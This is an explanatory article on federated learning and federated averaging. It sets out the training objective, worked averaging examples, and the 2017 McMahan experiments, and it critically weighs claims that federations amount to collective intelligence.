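# Federated Learning as a Model of Collective Intelligence: What Aggregating Local Models Does and Does Not Achieve

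## How federated learning trains one model on many devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on examples that stay with many separate holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the altered copy to a central server, which averages the copies into a new shared model. The cycle then repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), which described "a loose federation of participating devices" coordinated by a server. They called the devices clients, a term that now also covers institutions.

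Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for personalised speech recognition in Siri, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Other groups have used it to train models on medical records from several hospitals and fraud detectors on financial data from several banks.

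*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), which grew out of a workshop at Google's Seattle office, gives the traditional definition of federated learning. Several clients work on one learning problem, and a central server or service provider coordinates them. "Each client's raw data is stored locally and not exchanged or transferred", and the clients send "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation" instead. A focused update carries the minimum of information that the learning task needs, and the server merges updates as early as it can. The definition excludes peer-to-peer schemes, in which clients exchange models directly without a server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), by Google researchers, instead proposes a definition based on privacy principles, which does not require raw data to stay with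 the client.

### Data that nobody can gather in one place

A keyboard that predicts the next word has to be trained on examples of people typing. People write text messages differently from encyclopedia articles, so Wikipedia is a poor substitute, even though it is easy to obtain. The right examples are on users' phones, mixed with passwords and private conversations, so a company has good reason not to copy them all to a data centre. They also need no separate labelling, because the next word the user types is the correct prediction. McMahan and colleagues looked for problems like this one, where the data on devices are better for training than any substitute, are sensitive or bulky, and can be labelled from what users do.

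Federated learning is a poor fit for many problems. *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), Google's announcement of the method, gives two examples. Recognising dog breeds requires carefully labelled pictures, and the training data for Gmail's spam filters are already in the cloud.

Hospitals face a different version of this problem. The law treats medical records as a special category of data, and one hospital may see too few patients with a particular disease to train a useful model. A European Union (2025) guide to federated learning for data-protection specialists describes both obstacles and presents the method as a way to learn from several health services without moving their records.

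### What the training minimises

A model contains a long list of adjustable numbers called its weights, written together as w. For any training example, a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is with those weights, and training means searching for a w that makes the average loss small.

Suppose K clients hold n examples between them, and client number k holds nₖ of these. Let Fₖ(w) stand for the average loss on client k's own examples. McMahan and colleagues set the goal of federated learning as finding the w that minimises

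f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

where Σₖ means a sum over all K clients. Each client's average loss counts in proportion to its share of the examples. Since Fₖ(w) is itself a sum of losses divided by nₖ, the nₖ cancels, and f(w) turns out to be the plain average loss over all n examples, exactly as if they lay in one place. So the target is the same as in ordinary training. Only the route to it differs, because no computer ever sees all the terms of the sum.

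Weighting clients by their number of examples gives someone who types ten times as much as a neighbour ten times the influence on the shared keyboard model. In *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) instead give every client equal weight in the objective. Avent and colleagues doubt that treating all examples equally makes sense when clients differ a lot, and mention capping each user's contribution as an alternative.

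### One round

Training proceeds in rounds. In outline, and close to the template that Avent and colleagues give, a round goes like this:

1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone usually offers itself only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends the selected clients the current weights, along with a program for training them.
3. Each client trains the model for a while on its own examples.
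4. Each client returns its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the ones it received.
5. The server averages what came back, in proportion to the number of examples behind each return. The average becomes the shared model for the next round.

For phones, Avent and colleagues say a training round typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of one million to ten billion. Training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over roughly one to ten days. The system is designed for 5% or more of the phones in any round to drop out, perhaps because an owner unplugged one, and the server can continue without the slow ones. Owners should not notice the training. McMahan and Ramage had suggested that a phone could use its own improved copy of the model immediately, but Avent and colleagues describe these copies as disposable and say engineers test the finished model before releasing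 it.

The averaging step is simple arithmetic. Take a model with a single weight and two clients. Client A has 100 examples and returns the weight 0.2. Client B has 300 examples and returns 0.6. The new shared weight is

(100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5

An unweighted average would have given 0.4. The divisor here is 400 because the two participating clients hold 400 examples. If the whole federation held 4,000 examples and the server divided by that number, the weight would fall to 0.05 only because the other clients did not take part in this round. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in a real model, and the keyboard-style language model in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has almost five million.

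Averaging the changes gives the same answer. If the server sent out 0.4, then A changed the weight by −0.2 and B changed it by +0.2. The weighted average change is −0.05 + 0.15 = +0.1, which again leads to 0.5. Reddi and colleagues use this equivalence to treat the average change as a suggested direction. The server can then take a longer or shorter step in that direction, or adjust the step for each weight separately. In plain averaging, it applies the average change as is. Either way, the server needs only the average and never has to see an individual client's update. The designers intended this, and McMahan and Ramage note that a cryptographic protocol can then hide the individual updates.

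### From one gradient to many local steps

The main design decision is how much each device trains in step 3. Training usually uses gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the computer moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this, estimating the gradient each time from a small batch of examples.

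The most direct federated version is FedSGD. Each selected client computes one gradient, gₖ, over all its examples at the current weights and sends it in. The server then updates

w ← w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step, and n now counts only the examples of the clients that take part. When every client takes part, the weighted sum of the gₖ equals the gradient of f, so FedSGD performs exactly the step that gradient descent would take on the pooled data. With a random selection of clients it is right on average. The trouble is the price: one small step for a complete round of communication.

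McMahan and colleagues noticed that the server gets the same result if each client takes the step itself and the server averages the resulting weights. Nothing then stops a client from taking many steps before it replies. That is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and three settings control it:

- C is the fraction of clients that the server selects in each round.
- E is the number of passes, or epochs, that each selected client makes over its own examples.
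- B is the batch size, the number of examples a client uses for each step.

Client k therefore takes E · nₖ / B steps per round. With 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and five epochs, it takes 300 steps. With one epoch and all the examples in a single batch, it takes one step, and FedAvg is the same as FedSGD.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks may produce a useless model, because two networks can reach equally good answers with quite different weights. McMahan and colleagues saw this happen when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When the two networks started from the same weights and trained on different examples, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients a common starting point by restarting them all from the shared model in every round.

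Clients take several local steps between messages because phones compute quickly but communicate slowly. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and clients that would join only a few rounds a day, while Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Optimization*, thought a single round a day might be realistic. Each phone has a fast processor and holds few examples, so extra passes over the data take very little time. They don't make the message larger either, because an update contains one number per model weight, however many steps the client takes and however much data it holds. Taking more local steps therefore makes more progress per message. Jung (2026), in the textbook *Federated Learning*, notes that a client that stopped after one step would sit idle until the server had received every client's update. McMahan and Ramage reported 10 to 100 times less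 communication than with the one-gradient version.

There is a limit. Push local work to the extreme, and each client trains to the end on its own data before the server averages once. McMahan and colleagues cite theoretical results, for simple (convex) problems with evenly shuffled data, that in the worst case this single average is no better than one client's model. Long local training also pulls each copy towards what suits its own client, an effect that researchers call client drift. Reddi and colleagues worked out how far one can go for close relatives of FedAvg in which the server adapts its step sizes. In their analysis more local steps reduce the number of rounds as long as the steps per round stay within the order of

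T · σ_l² / σ_g²

Here T is the number of rounds, σ_l² measures how much gradients vary from example to example within a client, and σ_g² measures how much the clients' gradients differ from the overall gradient. If all clients had the same data distribution, σ_g² would be zero and the number of local steps could be very large. The more the clients differ, the fewer local steps are useful.

### How clients' data differ

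When training examples are shuffled and assigned to clients at random, the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID). Each client then holds a small random sample of the whole dataset, and its loss Fₖ(w) equals the overall loss f(w) on average. Data centres can arrange this because they control the shuffling. In federated learning, the data stay where people produce them, so they are non-IID, and McMahan and colleagues warn that Fₖ may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f.

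Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data by what varies. The inputs, or features, may vary while the rule linking them to the correct answers, or labels, stays the same. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. The mix of labels may also vary, which researchers call label skew. Photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos, and some groups use emoji that others never use. Most experiments on non-IID data create label skew artificially, by sorting a public dataset by label and giving each simulated client only a few labels. The same label can also go with different inputs, since a parked car in January is covered in snow in some places but not others. The same input can also have different labels, because two people who type the same opening words may want to finish the sentence differently.

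That last case is harder than the handwriting one. One shared model can in principle learn a single rule connecting inputs to answers, however unevenly the inputs are spread across clients. But when clients disagree about the right answer to the same input, no single model given only that input can satisfy them all, and the model may need some adaptation to each client, known as personalization.

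The amount of data also varies between clients, by orders of magnitude according to Konečný and colleagues. Availability skews the data too, though less visibly. Phones qualify for training mostly at night, when they are charging and on wi-fi, so at any given hour most updates come from certain longitudes. McMahan and colleagues expected speakers of American and British English to plug in at different times, so the mix of dialects in training would change with the time of day. Real federations probably have all of these effects at once.

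### Many phones or a few institutions

The two common types of federation are cross-device, which connects huge numbers of phones or other devices, and cross-silo, which connects a small number of organisations. Avent and colleagues, and later Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021) in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, attribute most of the practical differences between the two types to the number of clients and how reliably they participate.

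| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones, wearables, sensors | Hospitals, banks, companies |
| Number of clients | Up to about ten billion | Usually 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A small fraction at any time | Almost all, almost always |
| Participation | Often once in a whole training run | Most or all rounds |
| Memory between rounds | None | Clients can store information |
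| Usual bottleneck | Communication | Computation or communication |

The row on memory matters because some methods of correcting for differences between clients require each client to store information from earlier rounds, which is possible for a hospital but not for a phone that takes part only once.

Organisations that train a model together may be competitors, and a bank that contributes good data may reasonably object if a rival that contributes little receives the same model. Organisations may also hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one city might about their shared customers. Neither then has complete examples, so training across the two requires a very different procedure from FedAvg. The formula for f(w) describes the simpler case, in which every client holds the same kind of record.

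### Local, pooled and ensemble models

One useful baseline for a federated model is the local model a client gets by training alone on its own data. If the federated model is no more accurate than the local one, the client gains no accuracy by joining. Avent and colleagues expect federated models to be more accurate when each client has little data and the clients are similar, and local models to be much more accurate when the right answer for the same input differs between clients. In 2019 they listed as an open question whether anyone could guarantee a client a federated model at least as accurate as its local one.

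The choice of test data can decide the result. If all of a client's examples have the same label, a local model that always predicts that label scores perfectly on the client's own data but gets every example with a different label wrong.

A pooled model is trained on all the clients' data gathered in one place. Because f(w) is also the pooled objective, the gap between the pooled and federated models shows how much accuracy was lost by not pooling the data. In practice the pooled model often cannot be trained, because the ban on gathering the data is the reason for the federation. Researchers therefore split a public dataset among simulated clients and train both ways. McMahan and colleagues did this with an image benchmark, and FedAvg came within about a percentage point of the accuracy of pooled training.

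An ensemble keeps the clients' models separate and combines their predictions by averaging or voting. In the one-weight example, if the model multiplies its input x by the weight, client A predicts 0.2x and client B predicts 0.6x. Their weighted average is 0.5x, the same prediction the model makes with the averaged weight. The two methods agree here because the model is linear. A neural network's output is not proportional to its weights, so averaging weights and averaging predictions generally give different results. The members of an ensemble don't need a common starting point or the same design, and the clients have to exchange models only once. But whoever uses the ensemble must store and run every member, which is feasible with five hospitals but not with a million phones. Where both methods are possible, comparing them shows whether repeatedly merging weights achieves anything that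 combining the separate models' predictions would not.

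## The claim that federated learning is a form of collective intelligence

Some researchers see federated learning as more than a way to train a model. *The Rise of Federated Intelligence* (2024), a short paper by Guodong Long of the University of Technology Sydney, presents it as a route to collective intelligence, by which Long means a group of AI agents that can do more together than any one of them can alone. The paper appeared in the early-career track of IJCAI, a large AI conference.

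### Long's proposal

Long wants to connect the AI models that people customise separately. These start from a foundation model, which is a large model trained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to their own purposes. Anyone can download an open one, such as Llama, and adjust it cheaply with private examples. The model-sharing site Hugging Face holds many of these customised models, but none of them gains anything from the others.

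In the proposed system, each participant, such as a hospital, a phone user or a robot, has an agent built on a foundation model and keeps a private record of its own experience. Agents train on their own records, and a central server coordinates the learning and consolidates the knowledge they have in common. Each agent keeps the expertise it gained from its own data. Agents don't have to send whole models, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the foundation model and trains only a small add-on, which Long puts at about 0.01% of the size of the weights it stands in for. Hospitals and banks would get separate shared models rather than one average of all participants, and with participants from many fields, a graph or hierarchy would steer each one towards similar peers.

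All this differs from ordinary FedAvg in what it optimises. FedAvg looks for one set of weights, w. Long gives each agent i its own weights, W⁽ⁱ⁾, and suggests as one possible goal the lowest average loss over all M agents:

minimise (1/M) · Σᵢ L(Dᵢ; W⁽ⁱ⁾)

where Dᵢ is agent i's data and L is the loss. Nothing in this expression links one agent's weights to another's. If every agent minimises its own term by training alone, the sum is already as small as it can get. Long notes that designers usually add terms that help models generalise, so any benefit from collaborating would have to come from those terms, or from a part of the model that all the agents share. The formula doesn't yet contain the collaboration that the paper is about.

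Long also suggests a shared memory. Willing agents would contribute some of their non-sensitive raw data, and the central coordinator would keep the most valuable items. The traditional definition of federated learning, from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, rules out exchanging raw data.

Finally, Long expects the agents to work together on complex tasks. For example, robots might explore a place together and share what they find. This is the least developed part of the proposal. Averaging weights is a way to train models, and Long gives no procedure for trained agents to split a task, check one another's work or combine their results.

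Long ran no experiments and cites other groups' results, for instance on recommendation systems, which Long considers the most promising application. The paper shows that these components can be described as one design, but its predictions go much further. Long expects agents to raise their "IQ" by learning from one another, and expects existing federations of phones, hospitals and banks to evolve easily into collective intelligence for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability. Because many users would each control an agent, Long thinks there is no need to worry about a single super-AGI taking over, and compares each user's share of power to a vote in a democracy. This comparison leaves out the central server, which merges the updates and selects the shared data in Long's design. Whoever runs it has powers that no voter has, and Long proposes no limit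 on them.

### Interacting units without a coordinator

Long cites Ha and Tang (2021) for the term "collective intelligence". Their survey, *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, written at Google Brain, uses the term for the group intelligence that emerges from interactions between many individuals. By emergence they mean that the group has properties its members lack on their own and acquire only by interacting. According to their summary, earlier writers credit the success of such groups to diversity, independence and decentralisation.

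The survey's examples differ greatly from a server with clients. In one, a small network at each pixel of a handwritten digit receives only that pixel as input and exchanges messages with its immediate neighbours. After many exchanges, the networks' outputs converge on which digit they are part of. In another, small networks each drive one joint of a simulated robot, using local sensors and messages from neighbouring joints. The robot learns to walk, and the same networks can control some bodies that were not included in training, such as creatures with extra legs. The survey covers four areas of deep learning that have adopted such ideas, and federated learning is not one of them.

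Phones in a federation communicate only with the server, and when training ends, each phone runs the finished keyboard model by itself. The pixel networks, however, need their neighbours every time they recognise a digit.

Still, the survey's systems are less decentralised than they first appear. Researchers trained the robot's joint controllers together on one shared reward, and in one project gave them all identical weights. The controllers therefore learn as a single system, then cooperate without a centre when they run. Federated clients, by contrast, learn separately under a coordinator and don't cooperate when the model is in use. Anyone who makes "no central control" the test has to say whether it applies to training or to use.

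Long also disagrees with Ha and Tang's survey about competition. Long says competition among agents has reduced the capability of traditional collective systems, and wants federations to collaborate instead. Ha and Tang include competition among the interactions that produce group intelligence, and cite game-playing agents that exceeded human performance by playing against one another.

### How later papers use the label

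In some later work, the label adds little. Collins and Wang (2025) use "collaborative intelligence" in the subtitle of their survey of federated learning, but their abstract covers the usual topics of local training, aggregation, non-IID data and privacy.

*A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Long's idea. Its goal is a personalised model for each participant instead of a single global model. It also reports measurements, which Long's paper does not. With the FATE-LLM system, clients that fine-tuned a language model together generally did better than clients that fine-tuned alone, on two scores that compare a model's text with a reference text. Another system, WorldLM, reached up to 1.91 times the performance of standard federated learning but only came close to that of fully local personalised models. A method can therefore perform much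 better than standard federated learning without giving clients a better model than they could train alone.

*Beyond Federated Learning* (2026), a design for AI agents in medicine, instead reserves the term "collective intelligence" for a layer that pools what it calls trajectories "rather than averaging model parameters". Trajectories are standardised records that keep their meaning, and clinics could add them at any time, without synchronised rounds. The shared result could be a knowledge graph, a store that agents consult while reasoning, or a set of updated reasoning templates. A person could read at least some of these, unlike an average of several million weights.

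Song, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Networked AI*, describe a network of different kinds of agents that generate their own training data by interacting and keep adapting after deployment. They distinguish this from federated learning and swarm intelligence because it combines continual change through communication with control of the whole system. Their agents aim to do more than minimise a "static empirical risk", which is exactly what the federated objective f(w) is. Central coordination doesn't disqualify federated learning for them, because their own design has a top layer that regulates all the agents. The difference is that their agents keep interacting. Writers who emphasise decentralisation draw the boundary elsewhere, so whether a federation counts as collective intelligence depends on whose definition is used.

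### Broad definitions and a measured one

The loosest definition comes from Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors. *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* (Malone and Bernstein) counts families, armies, countries and companies as collectively intelligent, because all of them at least sometimes act collectively in ways that seem intelligent. *Collective Intelligence* (Malone and Woolley, 2020) defines the term in nearly the same words and distinguishes specialised from general collective intelligence.

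Federated learning easily meets this definition, since many phones act together and a keyboard that guesses the next word seems intelligent. But a rack of computers splitting up an ordinary training job would also meet it. The definition is useful for marking out a field of study, but meeting it doesn't show whether the members gained anything by joining.

*Collective Intelligence: A Taxonomy and Survey*, by Feijuan He and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which the intelligence of the whole must exceed that of the individuals. It sorts collectives into three paradigms, isolation, collaboration and feedback, according to whether the members interact and whether the aggregation process includes feedback. FedAvg seems to belong under feedback, because clients don't interact with each other but each continues training from the average of their models. An ensemble that takes a single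 vote among separately trained models looks like isolation.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) made collective intelligence measurable in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called g, for general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups and called it c. They define a group's collective intelligence as its general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

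In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores and the next for 18%. A group's score on the first factor, c, predicted its checkers result, with a correlation of 0.52, but neither the average nor the highest individual intelligence in the group significantly predicted it. In a second study of 152 groups with two to five members, the two factors accounted for 44% and 20%. Groups had higher c when their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, and lower c when a few people did most of the talking.

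These results are contested. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that two artifacts had inflated the correlations. Some participants may have made little effort, which would lower a group's scores on every task and make the tasks look related. The data were also nested, so observations within a cluster were not independent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support the artifact explanation, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

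*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted its c better than its members' skill did. Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, which matters because *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review, found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. Only seven of the review's 19 samples came from independent researchers. The review put the correlation between c and performance on a separate task at 0.26, half of what the first study had found.

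Researchers still disagree about what c consists of. *High-performing teams* found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and the causes that Woolley and colleagues had proposed, including turn-taking in conversation. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 22 studies, with the same numbers of people and groups as the 2021 analysis. They now favour a hierarchy in which collective memory, attention and reasoning make up the general factor.

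Even if c is real, it is hard to apply to federated learning. It describes how groups differ from one another, so measuring it would require running dozens of federations through the same tasks and checking whether the ones that did well on some also did well on the rest. It also doesn't measure whether a group outperforms its members. In the second study, 63 people did the final design task alone, but Woolley and colleagues used their scores to show that individual intelligence predicts individual results, not to compare them with the groups' scores.

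### Crowd error and diversity

For predictions, the gain from combining members has an exact formula. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, a talk by Scott Page of the University of Michigan, gives it in words as crowd error = average individual error − diversity. It is known as the diversity prediction theorem. If t is the true value, sᵢ is member i's guess and m is the average of all n guesses, then

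(m − t)² = (1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − t)² − (1/n) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − m)²

Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. The crowd's guess is their average, 11.

| | Guess | Squared distance from the truth, 10 | Squared distance from the crowd, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 16 | 25 |
| Second person | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Third person | 15 | 25 | 16 |
| Average | 11 | 15 | 14 |

The crowd's estimate is off by 1, so its squared error is 1, which equals 15 − 14. Here the crowd is also more accurate than its best member, whose squared error is 4.

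The formula holds for any numbers. Each person's miss, sᵢ − t, equals (sᵢ − m) + (m − t). When we square this and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because the guesses above the average balance those below it. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) calls the crowd's advantage over a randomly picked member "a mathematical fact" and explains that it also holds for other strictly convex measures of distance. Diversity can't be negative, so the crowd is never worse than its members are on average, but it can be worse than the best of them.

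For example, if the first person guesses 11 instead of 6, that person's squared error falls from 16 to 1, but the crowd's rises from 1 to about 7.1. All three guesses are now too high, so their errors no longer offset one another, and the best member is much more accurate than the crowd.

More diversity does not by itself make a crowd more accurate either. If the second person guesses 24 instead of 12 and the other original guesses stay the same, diversity rises from 14 to 54, but the average individual error rises from 15 to 79, so the crowd's error becomes 25. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work and its use in political theory, points out that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the formula. Perfectly accurate members always make a perfect crowd, but no amount of diversity guarantees a good one. *Collective Error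 = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the theorem as a rearrangement of the bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical identity, and objects to using it as an argument for deferring to majority opinion.

The theorem applies directly to an ensemble, which averages its members' predictions. Under squared error, any ensemble whose members disagree has a lower error than its average member, whatever the data. FedAvg averages weights instead, and McMahan and colleagues' failed attempt to average two digit-recognition networks shows that the guarantee does not extend to averaging the weights of neural networks. When a federated neural network beats its average member, the result is therefore experimental rather than a mathematical necessity, though still modest.

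### Four tests for a federation

These definitions suggest four tests, each of which needs a different comparison.

1. Does the group beat its members, including the best one? Long's own definition requires this, since the group is supposed to be more capable than each individual. The federated model therefore has to beat the best local model as well as the average one. The comparison should use each client's own data and also data from all the clients. A win also needs careful reading. The federated model has learned from more examples than any single client holds, so it may be better only because more data help.

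2. Does difference among the members help? Page's arithmetic rewards differences that make errors cancel. In a federation, a hospital that sees unusual patients gives the others examples they lack, but differing data also cause client drift. Splitting one dataset among simulated clients, first evenly and then unevenly, measures only the harm, because the examples are the same both times. To measure the benefit, a researcher has to give a client partners whose data differ from its own, then equally large partners whose data resemble its own, and see which federation improves its model more.

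3. Do members respond to one another or divide the work? Interaction is central for Ha and Tang and for Woolley and colleagues. In FedAvg a client responds to the others only by training onwards from their average, and all clients do the same job. An ensemble has no such feedback, so it is the right comparison here. Dividing the work would require more, such as Long's specialised agents each handling the part of a problem they know best.

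4. Does the ability extend across tasks? In an article for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Woolley separates research on what makes a team good at one task from research on what lets a group perform varied tasks over time. A federated keyboard model that only predicts words has, at most, what Malone and Woolley call specialised collective intelligence. Language models can do many tasks, but that breadth may come from the foundation model that every client started with. The federation gets credit only for what it adds, so the federated and local models have to take the same varied set of tests, and the federated one has to come out ahead on most of them.

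## The 2017 experiments that introduced federated averaging

The original evidence for federated averaging comes from experiments that McMahan and colleagues presented at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in April 2017. They asked how many rounds of communication it takes to train a decent model, which is a narrower question than any of the four tests above. The results are now dated. All the clients were simulated, and the largest network had about five million weights. But a small side experiment in the paper, on two digit-recognition networks, bears directly on whether averaging weights is a sound way to combine what separate learners know.

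### Rounds needed on four tasks

The first task was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. McMahan and colleagues divided the images among 100 clients, 600 each, in two ways. For the IID version, they shuffled the images before dividing them. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, split them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two digits. Ten clients took part in each round, and the researchers counted the rounds a network of about 1.7 million weights needed to recognise 99% of the test images.

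With FedSGD, where each client sends one gradient per round, this took 626 rounds on the shuffled data and 483 on the two-digit split. In the best FedAvg setting, each client made 20 passes over its images in batches of ten, or 1,200 steps per round. This setting needed 18 rounds on the shuffled data and 173 on the two-digit split.

| Task | How clients' data were split | Target accuracy | FedSGD rounds | FedAvg rounds | Reduction |
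|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Shuffled | 99% | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| Digits (MNIST) | Mostly two digits each | 99% | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Next character, Shakespeare | Shuffled | 54% | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Next character, Shakespeare | By speaking role | 54% | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Shuffled | 82% | 6,600 | 630 | 10× |
| Next word, social-media posts | By author | 10.5% | 820 | 35 | 23× |

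Extra local computation did not always reduce the number of rounds. On the two-digit split, three of the eight FedAvg settings took more rounds than FedSGD, and the slowest took 1,000, about twice as many. The best setting took 173 rounds but required more computation. Clients made 20 passes over their data in each round, or 3,460 in total, while FedSGD clients made 483. On the shuffled data, the same setting needed fewer passes as well as fewer rounds than FedSGD.

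The reductions also come after a search over learning rates. McMahan and colleagues tried 11 to 13 rates for most settings and reported results for the best one, and they trained over 2,000 models in the first part of the study. A real federation would have to use communication rounds for that search.

FedAvg was also slightly more accurate on the digits. It reached 99.44% after 300 rounds, while FedSGD reached 99.22% after 1,200 and had not improved by round 6,000. The authors guessed, but did not test, that averaging models works a bit like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

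### Why Shakespeare was easier by role

In the second task, the model had to predict the next character in a line from Shakespeare's plays. Each of the 1,146 clients held the lines of one speaking role, so the clients' data differed in both content and amount. For comparison, the researchers also divided the same text evenly and at random among clients.

At its best setting, FedAvg reached the target in 41 rounds when the text was split by role, against 192 when it was shuffled. Splitting by role had slowed FedSGD, and the digit experiments gave reason to expect the same for FedAvg.

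McMahan and colleagues conjecture that the large roles explain most of this. At the best setting the average client took about 37 steps per round, so a role with ten times the average text would have taken about 370, and its weights would have counted ten times as much in the average. Such a client can make a lot of progress on its own between messages. In the shuffled version every client had the same amount of text. They also mention that uneven versions of the digit task were slightly easier for FedAvg, which fits their conjecture. But they report no run with uneven sizes and shuffled lines, which would separate the effect of size from the effect of who is speaking. So the result is weak evidence that differences in content help a federation, the second of the four tests. It is also a result about speed, since both versions had the same 54% target.

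Training on Shakespeare could stall or diverge when clients made very many passes over their lines in each round.

### CIFAR-10 and half a million authors

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. It has no natural division into users, so McMahan and colleagues shuffled it and gave 100 clients 500 training images each. They did not try an uneven split. This was the only task on which they also trained a model on pooled data, and that model reached 86% accuracy after 197,500 steps. FedAvg reached 85% after 2,000 rounds, and FedSGD never reached 85%. The best networks of the time scored 96.5%, but McMahan and colleagues only wanted to compare training methods on the same modest network.

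The pooled model needed 99,000 steps to reach 85% accuracy, and FedAvg needed 2,000 rounds. If each step counts as a round, FedAvg has a 50-fold advantage, but only in communication. Its clients processed 50 million images (counting repeats), about five times as many as the pooled run.

The last task most closely resembled a phone keyboard's. The researchers grouped ten million public social network posts by writer, which gave over 500,000 clients with at most 5,000 words each, and tested next-word prediction on posts by other people. With 200 clients per round, FedAvg needed 35 rounds to predict 10.5% of next words exactly from a vocabulary of 10,000, while FedSGD needed 820. Those 35 rounds used 7,000 client updates, so FedAvg reached this accuracy with data from at most 1.4% of the writers. For this model, five passes over each client's data per round did slightly worse than one.

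These four tasks provide little evidence on whether the group beats its members, because the authors trained no purely local models on them for comparison. In the two-digit split, a client working alone couldn't name the eight digits it had never seen, so it would get roughly a fifth of the test images right, against 99% for the shared model. A local model would be far harder to beat on the client's own two digits, but the authors didn't measure that. They also didn't compare FedAvg with an ensemble.

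### Two networks that average to nothing

To test how risky it is to average weights, McMahan and colleagues used a smaller digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. A hidden unit is an intermediate value that the network computes between input and output. They trained two copies, each on its own 600 images, for 20 passes, which was about when the copies began to overfit. Then they mixed the two sets of weights in 50 different proportions and measured each mixture's loss on all 60,000 images.

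Averaging two copies of the model worked well only when they started from the same random initialization. In that case, their equal-weight average performed better than either copy. Both copies were trained on random samples of all ten digits, so the test doesn't show how well averaging works for clients that hold different digits.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what goes wrong. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

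A(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Network B is the same network with its units in the opposite order. The order of addition makes no difference, so B(x) = x as well, but the weights are in different positions.

| | Input to unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Unit 1 to output | Unit 2 to output | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
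| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Averaged weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged predictions | | | | | 3 |

The averaged weights are all zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every x, even though both original networks correctly output x. Averaging their predictions still gives x.

Large networks have a huge number of such reorderings. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) counts them by multiplying the number of ways to order the units in each hidden layer. For the 2017 network with two layers of 200 units, the result has 750 digits. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starts settle on the same order.

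Page's theorem has no counterpart for averaged weights. In this example, both original networks have zero error, but the merged network has a squared error of 9 at x = 3.

FedAvg avoids the trap by starting all clients from the same network in every round. Suppose two clients start from network A and drift a little. One ends with input weights 1.1 and −0.9 and output weights 0.9 and −1.1. The other ends with input weights 0.9 and −1.1 and output weights 1.1 and −0.9. Each outputs 0.99x, and so does their ensemble. Averaging their weights gives network A again, which outputs x, so here the merged network is slightly better than either client or the ensemble. Averaging makes sense because unit 1 still has the same function in both clients. The gap of 0.01 between the merged network and the ensemble is the product of two drifts of 0.1, so it would be a hundred times smaller if the clients had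 drifted a tenth as far.

### The closest things to a theorem

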